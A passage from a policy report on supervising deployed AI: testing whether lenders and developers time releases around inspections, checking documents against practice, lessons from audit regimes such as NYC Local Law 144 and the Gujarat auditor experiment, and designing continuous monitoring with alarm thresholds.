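Supervisors can test for a rush by comparing launches before the two deadlines. The exemption for systems launched before August 2026 lasted four months, while the one for systems launched before December 2027 has no fixed end in most cases. If firms launch early to gain an exemption, launches should bunch more before the second deadline. Year-end budgets could also cause a rise in November 2027, but they should affect AI in regulated products too, even though its deadline is eight months later. A rise in credit-scoring and hiring systems but not in AI for regulated products would therefore be much better evidence of a rush.

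Supervisors should also look at what happens after the deadline. A provider that wants to keep its exemption has a reason to avoid large updates, or to split them into small ones. The exemption could last for years for a fixed statistical model, but a system built on a vendor's language model would probably lose it when the vendor next replaced the model. Firms therefore seem more likely to rush out older kinds of AI before the deadline, and they might then be reluctant to repair them.

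The EU's planned database of high-risk systems will record only some launches. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that providers must register a system even if they think it is exempt from the high-risk category. But the Act does not apply to an unchanged system launched before the deadline, so the launches that matter most for this test may never appear in the database.

A launch could also influence which rules a regulator chooses. In the markets simulated in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026), releasing a new AI model sometimes led the regulator to pick different rules even though nobody used the model. The release could benefit one side of the market at the other's expense. This theory concerns the content of rules and gives no reason to expect releases at any particular point in an inspection cycle.

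### Using a system internally first

Anthropic published unusually exact dates for one model that it first used internally. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours, then gave staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026. It published the card 42 days later, on 7 April, when it announced that a limited set of partners would use the model for cyber defence.

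On the same day in February, Anthropic brought in the version of its safety policy that introduced Risk Reports. The most capable model in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was an older one, Claude Opus 4.6.

*Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a blog post, argues that the company should have published its risk discussion sooner. Anthropic's policy required one within 30 days of some internal deployments, though the author finds it unclear whether Mythos's deployment was one of them. The author thinks a stronger case rests on an earlier release to a few outside customers, which might have counted as public and required a discussion immediately.

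These dates fit both an attempt to keep Mythos out of the February report and ordinary caution. A company trying to keep the model out could have made its exclusion harder to dispute by waiting a few more days before giving it to staff. Anthropic also attributed the limited release to the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, and it published a system card even though it was not making the model generally available. The case shows how long internal use can precede a public safety report, but it is poor evidence of motive.

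Some internal models never reach the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model for coding and generating data. The company disclosed the model in a periodic risk report and said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are a more promising way to find risks from misaligned AI than checks on one model at its public release.

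The start of internal use is also hard to date. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party. Both states also require developers to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that word. A model can move gradually from an experiment to something staff rely on every day, so there may be no single release date to compare with an inspection.

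A limited release can raise the same problem. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories must finish assessing a model's systemic risks two weeks before placing it on the EU market. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* questions whether the EU had any authority over Mythos.

A supervisor could choose a measurable event instead, such as the first day on which 100 employees used the model or on which it changed code without human approval. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers disclose roughly how many employees have access, what tasks the models do and how long they run without human direction. If developers recorded those figures every week, a supervisor could work out the date itself.

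### Releases without safety documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card (also called a system card). Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that critics thought this broke the company's public commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Google said that it published one detailed technical report per model family and that the next was due after the 2.5 series became generally available. That would explain a delay without any wish to avoid scrutiny, although customers were already using the model.

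OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without separate system cards. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* first presented this as a serious lapse. It later added that the Pro versions were probably the ordinary models with extra computation, and that the practice went back at least to o3-pro. It still called for separate tests, because extra computation can make a system more capable in dangerous areas.

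Neither company had an inspection to avoid on a known date, so these cases are evidence of weak documentation, not of timing. The testing periods that miclchen lists suggest that developers may instead be choosing release dates for commercial reasons and fitting outside tests into whatever time is left. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, while under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations.

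### Buying from a vendor that nobody inspects

A lender could also buy a model instead of building one, to avoid questions about how it was built. The model would still be subject to examination, because bank examiners already ask about vendors and their subcontractors, but the lender could have fewer records to show them.

Small banks have an obvious reason to buy technology even if they aren't trying to avoid inspection. *Anatomy of banks* (2026) found that smaller banks adopted more information technology where local universities had a larger share of science and engineering graduates, which suggests that they have trouble hiring specialists from elsewhere. Banks with more deposits and more fee income also spent more on technology. These results help explain why banks' technology spending differs, but they don't show whether a bank launches systems at a particular point in its examination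 cycle.

A supervisor could look for avoidance by comparing AI in lending with AI in a use that examiners rarely ask about, such as writing advertisements. If examinations push lenders towards vendors, the share of AI systems bought from vendors should have grown faster in lending after examiners started asking about AI in 2026. If vendors have simply improved, that share should have grown in both uses.

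### Counting releases after an inspection

Suppose a supervisor collects the dates of 240 AI releases by lenders on 12-month inspection cycles. If release dates are unrelated to inspections, a quarter of the releases, or 60, should fall in the three months after an inspection, but the supervisor counts 84.

If each release is independent, the standard deviation of this count is

√(240 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 6.7

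The excess of 24 is therefore 3.6 standard deviations. An excess or shortfall that large would occur by chance about once in 3,000 tests.

But releases by the same lender are rarely independent. A lender may launch three models together because they share a new database, or release everything in April because its managers approve projects in March. The variance then grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

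where m is the number of releases per lender and ρ is the correlation between releases by the same lender. If 24 lenders made ten releases each and ρ is 0.22, the variance triples. The standard deviation rises to 11.6, and the same excess is only 2.1 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 25 tests. In effect, the supervisor has 80 independent releases instead of 240.

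The supervisor should choose the quarter before looking at the data. If it looks at all four quarters and reports the one with the most releases, the chance of finding an excess this large by luck is roughly 8%, and the result is no longer convincing.

The supervisor can allow for clustering by shifting each lender's releases around its inspection cycle by a random amount, keeping the gaps between them the same. A release that passes the end of the cycle wraps around to the beginning. The supervisor repeats this 10,000 times and counts how often 84 or more releases land in the quarter after an inspection. If lenders share a vendor that replaced its model on one day, their releases are not independent either, so the supervisor should shift all of those lenders' releases together.

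The expected count also depends on the length of the cycle. For lenders on an 18-month cycle, three months is a sixth of the time between inspections, so the expected count is 40. The actual time between inspections varies, so the supervisor should calculate the expected share separately for each gap.

The release counts in the other quarters can help identify the cause. Each row of the table has 240 releases in total, and every row except the top one has 84 in the quarter after an inspection.

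| Explanation | First quarter after inspection | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No connection with inspections | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Lenders hold models back until the inspection is over | 84 | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| Lenders bring later releases forward | 84 | 36 | 60 | 60 |
| Lenders release extra fixes after findings | 84 | 52 | 52 | 52 |

When releases cluster, chance alone can easily move a quarter's count 12 away from the expected number. A count of 44 in the fourth quarter could therefore reflect either held-back releases or fixes made after inspection findings, and the supervisor would need to know when the releases were ready to tell which.

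This test can detect only large effects. With the variance tripled, a supervisor needs about 440 releases for an 80% chance of detecting a 40% excess, and about 7,000 to detect a 10% excess. A null result from 240 releases would therefore not show that lenders ignore the schedule.

The test does not work for the largest banks. According to the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, they have a dozen or more examinations under way at all times and examiners permanently on site, so almost any release comes just after one examination and just before another. The supervisor could still test releases against one narrow examination, such as a review of credit models, if the bank knew its date in advance.

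### Choosing a comparison group

Even an excess of many standard deviations in releases after inspections is not enough to show avoidance. If most lenders are inspected in the last quarter of the year and start new projects in January, the count will be high even if nobody thinks about examiners. The supervisor needs a comparison group of releases that are affected by the same unrelated causes but whose lenders have less to gain from avoiding an inspection.

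The simplest comparison is with the lenders' other software. Suppose the same lenders released 240 updates that examiners would not care about, and 78 of them came in the quarter after an inspection. Ordinary causes, such as busy staff or a new budget, would then explain most of the excess in AI releases. If only 60 came in that quarter, those explanations would look much less likely.

The supervisor can test whether lenders time AI releases around inspections or budget years by comparing lenders inspected in different months. If lenders follow their budget years, they would all release in January. If they are avoiding inspection, those inspected in March would release in April and those inspected in September would release in October.

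Banks examined alternately by federal and state supervisors allow another comparison. Columbia SIPA (2026) describes research that used this rotation, and confidential examination data from 2000 to 2023, to study the effects of stricter supervision. A supervisor of AI could compare AI releases around the stricter federal examinations with those around state examinations. Both kinds of examination occupy the bank's staff, so if releases were unusually frequent only after federal ones, that would suggest that banks were avoiding the tougher examiners. It could also mean that federal examiners found more faults to fix, so the supervisor should repeat the comparison using only examinations with no findings about AI.

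The most convincing comparison would use a change in inspection dates that lenders did not choose. The new $6 billion limit for the 18-month cycle may provide one, since as many as 188 more banks could qualify. If a bank's next examination moves from March to September 2027, and the bank was holding back a credit model until the examiners had left, it should release the model in October instead of April. Its budget year would not change, so a release timed to the budget should stay in April. The supervisor could compare these banks with similar ones whose dates did not move, but with perhaps one AI release per bank, it could detect only a large effect.

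In all of these comparisons, the supervisor should use both the date the bank expected the inspection and the date it happened. Examiners sometimes come early because a bank has just launched something risky. Counts based only on actual dates would then show many releases shortly before inspections, which could hide the gap that would appear if banks were holding releases back.

### The release logs a supervisor needs

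Supervisors know when they inspected each firm, but they may not know when the firm released its AI systems. A bank's inventory of models could show this, but some banks may not list their newest systems there because the 2026 guidance that asks for an inventory leaves out generative and agentic AI. Outside researchers may not know the inspection dates either, because bank examination data are confidential.

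Frontier developers' public release dates are easy to find, but the developers have had few regular inspections to compare them with. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist. New York requires large developers to register but not to list the systems they use internally.

For each AI system, a useful log would contain:

- the release date in the first approved plan, and every later change to it with the reason;
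- the date the system passed its last required test;
- the dates of first internal use, first real decision and full release;
- the vendor and model version, and any shutdown date the vendor had announced;
- any examiners' finding that the release was meant to fix.

The firm should record its reason for moving a release date when it makes the change, not years later when examiners ask. It should also log projects it postponed or abandoned, because a list of completed releases will not include a risky model that a lender dropped shortly before an inspection.

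Examiners can check some of the dates against the system's own records. If the log lists 4 April as the day of the first real decision but the decision files start the previous November, the lender either ran a long trial on real applicants or wrote down the wrong date.

These details matter even more when the supervisor suspects a single lender. Suppose all four of a lender's AI releases came in the quarter after an inspection. If releases were independent and evenly spread across the year, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. But among 500 lenders with four releases each, about two would show this pattern by chance, so the supervisor should treat it as a reason to read the lender's planning records. Records showing that the lender moved a tested model's release from November to April in the week it learned the examination date, and delayed nothing else, would be much stronger evidence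 than the count.

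## Checking whether documents describe practice or were written for examiners

A lender's planning records can explain why it moved a release, but only if they are accurate. The same applies to most of what examiners see, because inspections rely heavily on documents.

Examiners have good reasons to rely on documents. An examiner can read a 40-page validation report in an afternoon, while testing the model itself requires access, test cases and perhaps a week. Banks that fill in the same template are easy to compare. If a bank later gets into trouble, the examiner can also use the file to show that they asked the right questions. But lenders know what examiners read, and a lender that is short of time may improve the report instead of the model. Language models have made this easier because they can draft a thorough-looking validation report in minutes.

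### Out of date, ignored or falsified

Some documents were accurate when staff wrote them but are now out of date, such as a March validation report on a model that the vendor replaced in May.

Other documents describe a policy that nobody follows. The lender's procedures might require a person to review every refusal, but staff approve refusals fifty at a time. An examiner cannot discover this by reading the procedures, even recent ones.

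Falsified documents are the most serious problem, and FDA inspections of drug plants provide examples. *FDA Form 483s From India* (Brennan, 2015) reviews 50 of the forms on which FDA investigators list possible violations. At one plant, someone altered a report on microbes in the air while the company was photocopying it for the investigators. At another, a microbiologist wrote over the dates on old test plates with a black marker to make it look as if the plant had done the tests earlier. A third company's analysts had set their software to overwrite earlier test results, which deleted the originals.

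Investigators at that third company also noticed that its production records appeared to show one employee making two different products by hand at the same time, which is physically impossible.

These forms show what makes falsification easy. At one site, six shared accounts let users change or delete results without being traced. A lender whose engineers share one administrator account for the decision logs has the same weakness. The forms don't show how common falsification is, because they are more than ten years old and most of their observations concerned ordinary procedural faults.

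How examiners should respond depends on the problem they have found. A lender can update an old report in a week. If staff ignore a policy, the lender has to change either the practice or the policy. After finding a falsified record, examiners should stop relying on the lender's other records and look for evidence the lender does not control, such as the vendor's logs.

### When an audit becomes a ritual

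The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in his 1997 book *The Audit Society* that auditing can become a ritual. Auditors often check an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself, so the organisation learns to produce controls that are easy to audit. The audit then reassures people whether or not the work has improved.

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test of whether this argument applies to AI. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% / 50%, or 0.8. US agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no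 minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing the summary, whatever the result.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. In 86% of the audits, they could not identify when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires this date. Without version numbers, they also struggled to tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits. Some new reports overwrote the old ones at the same web address.

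An audit could also have little connection to the employer that published it. The city lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit that includes none of its own decisions. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in some of those the auditor had generated the scores with a random-number function.

Even accurate figures could mislead, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the example above also rejected 50 people whose sex the employer did not record. If all 50 were women, the tool advanced 40 of 150 women, and the ratio is 0.53 instead of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8 in this kind of worst case, compared with 28% if the missing applicants resembled the others.

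Part of the problem is that the city left so much unspecified. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors decide for themselves how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

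Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found only 14 audit reports. The researchers suspected that employers were posting favourable audits and withholding the others, since a bad result could attract a discrimination lawsuit. But an employer has wide discretion over whether its tool falls under the law, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. The title of Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) refers to this problem.

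### What the city found and what the state found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. In testimony on a later bill, DCWP said that it had not received many complaints and was taking an "education-first approach". The New York State Comptroller then tested the city's complaint hotline, and 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

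DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the 17 problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a firm that carries out such audits. They say both reviews relied on what the companies had published. Reading the documents more carefully revealed many more problems, but it could not show whether any of the tools treated applicants unfairly.

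DCWP promised to use interviews, tool demonstrations and reviews of system documentation. It declined to set up a process other than complaints for finding violations, or to investigate all the problems the Comptroller had identified. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources.

Enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that DCWP had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division, and was paying particular attention to algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to decide, before DCWP contacts them, who will respond and which records to keep. This is sensible advice, but investigators may then first see a file that somebody prepared for them.

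New York's experience fits Power's argument well, but the city barely enforced the law in its first two years. The audits might have been much better if someone had checked them.

### Changing who chooses and checks the auditor

An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much difference checking can make. The state requires heavily polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. A plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor, much as an AI developer will under the Illinois law.

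In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid. They randomly selected about half of 473 plants for the change, assigned each one an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeats earned more.

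At the other plants, many audits were little more than paperwork. These plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably took no readings.

Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke. When the colleges measured the same pollutant, 59% of plants were over the limit.

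The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously, with 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range, and more would have if plants had been aiming just below the limit to save money.

Across all pollutants, the new system reduced false reports of compliance from about 29 to about 5 per 100 readings. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

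About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, and the dirtiest plants had made most of the cuts. Plants had reason to worry about an honest report because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of them at least once in the year before the experiment. A lender would probably react less if its supervisor did nothing with an honest audit.

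The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how well any one of them works alone. Duflo and colleagues expected repeat readings to have only a weak effect if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business. Illinois and the White House Accord both let developers choose their auditors. Adding spot checks to those audits would help, but the improvement might be much smaller than in Gujarat.

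The right number of spot checks also depends on how many audits each auditor does. If a supervisor rechecks each audit with a 20% probability, an auditor with ten clients has an 89% chance of at least one recheck a year (1 − 0.8^10), compared with 36% for an auditor with two clients. Because there are so few frontier developers, the supervisor should repeat a random selection of tests from every audit.

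A supervisor can look for clustering in AI audits too. If the maximum allowed error rate is 3% and most lenders report between 2.7% and 3%, the supervisor should rerun their tests before concluding that anyone lied. The lenders may have stopped improving their models once they passed.

### What documents are good for

None of this justifies doing without documents. A lender that has to write down how it would shut off its credit model may discover that nobody has the authority to do so, or that the only engineer who knows how is about to leave. This benefit is plausible, though none of the studies above measures it.

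Records also let other people hold the lender to account later. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know which version of the model the lender used and what information went into it. At one drug company in Brennan's review, the FDA found 106 consumer complaints from a single year that the company had not properly reviewed. Investigators would have struggled to find these complaints if the company had not recorded them.

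A false document can also be useful evidence. If the lender has a written policy on human review but its logs show that nobody reviewed the refusals, it has much more to explain to examiners than if it had no policy and could say that it never promised review.

### The dispute over process and substance

Banks have long complained that examiners care too much about paperwork, and some regulators agree. PwC's *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025) quotes Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve warning that "overemphasis on process and supervisory box-checking can be a distraction" from financial risk. It also cites a former deputy director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who said that examiners often make banks write down informal practices that have worked for years and give trivial and serious issues equal weight.

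The best example is Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. Federal Reserve staff spent more than 20,000 hours supervising it in 2022 but didn't respond forcefully enough to its growing liquidity and interest-rate risks. The bank's board papers were written for examiners, concentrating on meeting regulatory standards and answering supervisors' findings instead of on managing the bank's risks.

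PwC proposes that sound banks identify their own problems and write a plan for fixing them, and that supervisors monitor the plan instead of conducting traditional examinations. This would save a lot of work, but it would replace many documents with one that the bank writes for its supervisor. It would also remove the months of testing that examiners use to find out whether a bank's documents are true. PwC, a consultancy whose customers probably include banks, answers that supervisors would keep access to the data and the power to return to full examinations.

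The agencies moved somewhat closer to the banks' view in 2025 and 2026, with fewer required examination tasks at community banks, the more lenient SR 26-2, and the August 2026 standards on material financial risks.

These changes make sense for a bank with good controls and untidy files, but they make less sense for AI models, whose faults may not show up as losses. Examiners could reasonably ignore a missing document if the bank can demonstrate the practice. They should still be able to criticise a bank whose practice contradicts its documents, even before it loses money.

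### Four checks, in order

Examiners can test documents against practice in four steps, starting with the quickest. Each problem tends to leave different traces.

| Check | Document is out of date | Staff ignore the policy | Someone falsified a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare versions | Running version is newer | Versions may match | Versions may match |
| Rebuild a past decision | Recent decisions come from a different version | Result matches, but the human review is missing or hurried | Result does not match, or the logs have gaps |
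| Look at file dates | Last edit came before the last change to the system | Staff edit the policy before inspections and rarely open it otherwise | File is newer than the events in it |
| Interview users | Staff readily describe the new system | Staff do not know the rule, or describe a shortcut | Accounts conflict with the record or with each other |

**Examiners can compare the documented version with the running one.** They take the version number, instructions and settings from the lender's documents and check them against the live system. If the lender holds the model's files, its engineers can compute a hash in front of the examiner. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so it should match the one in the validation report. If a vendor runs the model, the examiner can rerun the report's test cases and see whether the results are similar.

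A large bank may have hundreds of AI systems, but the examiner needs only a random sample. If 10% of the systems differ from their documents, the chance that a sample of 30 includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.9^30 = 96%

The examiner has to draw the sample from a complete list of systems, and the bank must not choose which ones to include. The check also has to be reliable. If it misses half of all mismatches, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 79%.

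If all 30 systems match, the examiner can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten of the bank's systems differ from their documents. Lowering that limit to 2% would require checking about 150 systems. A small lender with five AI systems should expect examiners to check them all.

An examiner can ask a lender to rebuild a past decision from its logs. The examiner picks a real refusal from the previous August, for example, much as an old rule let the Comptroller ask about any past day. The lender must then produce the applicant's data, the model version and the settings, and run the decision again. *Pramana* (2026), which proposes a way for AI agents to record evidence for their claims, notes that auditing an opaque hiring tool already requires this kind of reconstruction for each candidate. Reconstruction is much easier if the system saves the evidence when it makes the decision.

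The logs should also show who reviewed each refusal and how long the review took. A reviewer who signed off 600 refusals in an eight-hour day spent at most 48 seconds on each, on average. If the same reviewer appears to have worked on two cases at once all afternoon, the examiner should ask the same question the FDA investigators asked about those impossible production records.

**File creation dates can show whether staff wrote the documents for an examination.** Suppose the lender receives a letter in January announcing a March examination. It later hands over twelve monthly monitoring reports, but its computer records show that all twelve files were created in the second week of February. Either nobody was monitoring the model during the year, or staff kept rough notes and wrote them up for the visit.

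Documents dated shortly before an inspection may not have been written for it. Moving files to a new system can reset their creation dates, and a lender may update all its policies every February. Staff can also change a file's date deliberately. The examiner should therefore compare the dates with backups and emails, and look for inconsistencies, such as a report dated June that mentions a model version released in September.

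A document written for an examination can still be accurate and save everyone time by summarizing clearly. Its access records are often more informative than its creation date. If a lender has 40 loan reviewers and only two people have opened the review procedure in the past year, the reviewers are probably not following it closely.

Examiners should talk to the staff who handle applications, not just the managers who wrote the documents. It is better to ask a reviewer to open a recent case and show what they did than to ask whether they follow the policy. It also helps to ask what the reviewer does when the model seems wrong, and how often that has happened.

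Interviews work best last, because the examiner can use the logs to choose whom to interview. Otherwise the lender may offer its most careful employees, as some hospitals do for accreditation visits. The examiner might choose the reviewer with the 48-second cases and someone who often overrules the model, and interview them separately. If both describe the same shortcut and the logs confirm it, the examiner has good evidence that the written policy does not describe how the lender works.

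## Setting up continuous monitoring of deployed AI

Continuous monitoring, the ongoing collection and checking of data from a system in use, can reveal problems months before a scheduled inspection would. For example, examiners who visit a lender in March may discover, by comparing documents with logs, that its staff stopped reviewing refusals the previous June. Monitoring could have revealed this much sooner, to the great benefit of applicants, but only if somebody collected the right data and acted on them.

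### Three ways to arrange it

In the simplest arrangement, the deployer monitors its own system and keeps records, which examiners read when they visit. A supervisor can also require the deployer to report certain measures regularly, such as the number of refusals that staff overturned each week. Or the supervisor can access the deployer's data directly and run its own checks.

| Arrangement | When the supervisor learns of a fault | What the supervisor needs | Main weakness |
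|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer keeps records | At the next inspection, unless the deployer speaks up | Examiners who can search logs | A deployer that ignores a fault can leave it running for months |
| Deployer reports measures | At the next report | Common definitions, and staff to compare the reports | The supervisor sees only what it asked for, as the deployer calculated it |
| Supervisor has direct access | When its own checks find the fault | Engineers, secure systems and a legal right of access | Cost, privacy, and blame for any fault the supervisor misses |

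All three depend on complete logs.

### Choosing measures

The most useful measure of the lender's credit model would be its error rate, but the lender can't measure it quickly. A loan the model should have refused may not default for a year. If the model wrongly refuses someone, the lender never learns whether that person would have repaid.

This problem is common. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, with more than 250 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct answers needed to check an AI system's output often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist. A lender therefore also needs faster, less direct measures.

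| Measure | How soon it responds to a fault | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that staff find by rechecking a random sample | Days | Stricter or more careless staff |
| Share of decisions that staff overturn | Same day | Workload, or staff who have stopped checking |
| Complaints | Weeks | A news story, or an easier complaint form |
| Differences between groups of applicants | Weeks or months, since some groups are small | A change in who applies |
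| Changes in the applications themselves | Same day | An advertising campaign |
| Unpaid loans | A year or more | A recession |

Some of these are ambiguous on their own. If staff overturn fewer of the model's decisions, the model may have improved or the staff may have stopped paying attention, so the lender should also record how long each review takes. Differences between groups can be hard to measure. For example, US lenders generally may not ask credit-card applicants their race, so they have to estimate it from names and addresses.

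Participants in the NIST workshops also worried about the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are easy to find. For example, a lender's computers record response times automatically, but slow responses are rarely what harms an applicant.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, which a lender can use as a checklist: whether the system works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society. Most of the measures in the table concern whether the model works and how staff use it, and none would reveal that an attacker was copying applicants' data.

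### Baselines and drift

The lender compares each new figure with a baseline, which is the normal level of that measure. It might set the baseline from the model's first two months in service. If the model was already faulty then, the baseline will make the fault look normal, so the lender should also compare those months with the results of its pre-release tests.

Even a correct baseline can become outdated because of drift, a change in a system's performance as conditions change. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which asked how to measure medical AI in use, lists changes in patients, clinical practice, data inputs and infrastructure among the causes.

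A lending model can drift without anyone changing it. Suppose its error rate is 3% for employees and 8% for the self-employed. If the self-employed share of applicants rises from 10% to 20%, the overall error rate rises from 3.5% to 4%. The lender could detect this shift from the applications alone. In a recession, the applications might look the same while more applicants fail to repay, and the lender would have to wait for missed payments to detect the problem. A review that starts only when the software changes would miss both problems, which is a strong argument for continuous monitoring as well.

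Some monitoring tools compare each day's data with data from the previous few months. This moving baseline adjusts for the seasons, but it also adjusts to a slow decline and can hide it, just as comparing each update only with the previous one hides the total change. The lender should keep a second baseline fixed at the last independent review.

### False alarms and slow detection

Every measure varies a little from day to day, so the lender needs an alarm limit, a value beyond which staff investigate. A tight limit catches faults early but also causes false alarms.

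Suppose a supervisor follows 500 AI systems, with ten measures for each, and checks them all daily. It sets each limit so that a healthy system crosses it by chance on 0.1% of days. The expected number of false alarms a day is

500 × 10 × 0.001 = 5

If a monitoring system raises about 1,800 false alarms a year and each takes two hours to investigate, the false alarms alone occupy about two full-time staff. If real faults cause another 100 alarms a year, only about one alarm in 19 is real, and staff who keep finding nothing may stop looking carefully.

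The supervisor could loosen the limits, but would then detect faults later. Suppose a lender's staff recheck 400 randomly chosen refusals every day and normally overturn 40 of them (10%). The table shows the average time to notice that the model has become worse, assuming that days are independent and all 5,000 measures have the same false-alarm rate.

| Alarm when staff overturn at least | False alarms a day, all systems | Average wait if the true rate rises to 12% | Average wait if it rises to 15% |
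|---|---|---|---|
| 55 refusals | About 50 | 6 days | 1 day |
| 60 refusals | About 5 | 24 days | 2 days |
| 64 refusals | Fewer than 1 | 3 months | 3 days |

Large faults are easy to catch with any of these limits. The choice matters mainly for small ones, and for those the lender can do better by adding up the evidence from several days. Each day it calculates

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + refusals overturned − 44)

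44 is halfway between the normal 40 and the 48 that staff would overturn if the rate rose to 12%. On normal days S stays near zero. If the model worsens that much, S climbs by about four a day. Setting the alarm to go off when S reaches 25 causes roughly as few false alarms as the limit of 60 refusals, but it detects a rise to 12% in about a week instead of 24 days. Factories have used this method, the cumulative sum chart, since the 1950s.

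A supervisor can also compare lenders, which no single lender can do. Suppose 200 of the 500 systems run on the same vendor's model. If each has one alarm for overturned refusals, chance alone should set off one of the 200 about every five days. Five would go off on the same day by chance less than once in 400,000 days, so the alarms almost certainly share a cause, which may be a faulty update or something harmless, such as a public holiday. Each of the five lenders would see only its own alarm and might reasonably dismiss it. This is probably the best argument for having lenders report their measures instead of keeping them to themselves.

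Anyone setting up such a system will find little official guidance on which numbers to use. Rao and colleagues list baselines and thresholds among the gaps in current practice, and monitoring frequency among the open questions.

### Who responds, and how fast

An alarm helps people only once someone acts on it. Suppose the lender's model makes 2,000 refusals a day and staff recheck 400 of them. If the share of wrong refusals rises from 10% to 12%, the model wrongly refuses 32 more people a day among the 1,600 who don't get a recheck. If the lender takes 24 days to detect the rise, about 770 extra people are wrongly refused. Waiting another 30 days for a committee to meet adds 960. Better statistics could have prevented about 540 of the first 770 wrong refusals, but a faster decision would have prevented more.

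According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, urged hospitals buying AI devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. Bank examiners have been asking banks a similar question about kill switches.

A lender's plan might require an analyst to look at each alarm within one working day. If the analyst confirms a fault, the manager on duty could restore the last reviewed version or send every refusal to staff that same day, without asking the head of lending. The lender should rehearse these steps, and log every alarm and what staff did about it so that examiners can check a sample.

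The lender often needs the vendor's help to investigate an alarm. The lender sees which decisions its staff overturn, but only the vendor may know that it changed the model the night before. The contract should therefore set a deadline for the vendor to answer when the lender reports an alarm.

### What authorities require in December 2026

Official bodies agree that monitoring is important, but they agree less on how to do it. The NIST report documents problems but sets no requirements. In US banking, SR 26-2 calls for monitoring, but only of conventional models.

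The FDA is still collecting advice. In its 2025 request, it said that companies test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked what should trigger a closer evaluation and how firms respond when performance declines. MedTech Dive reported conflicting answers. Patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies opposed universal monitoring requirements.

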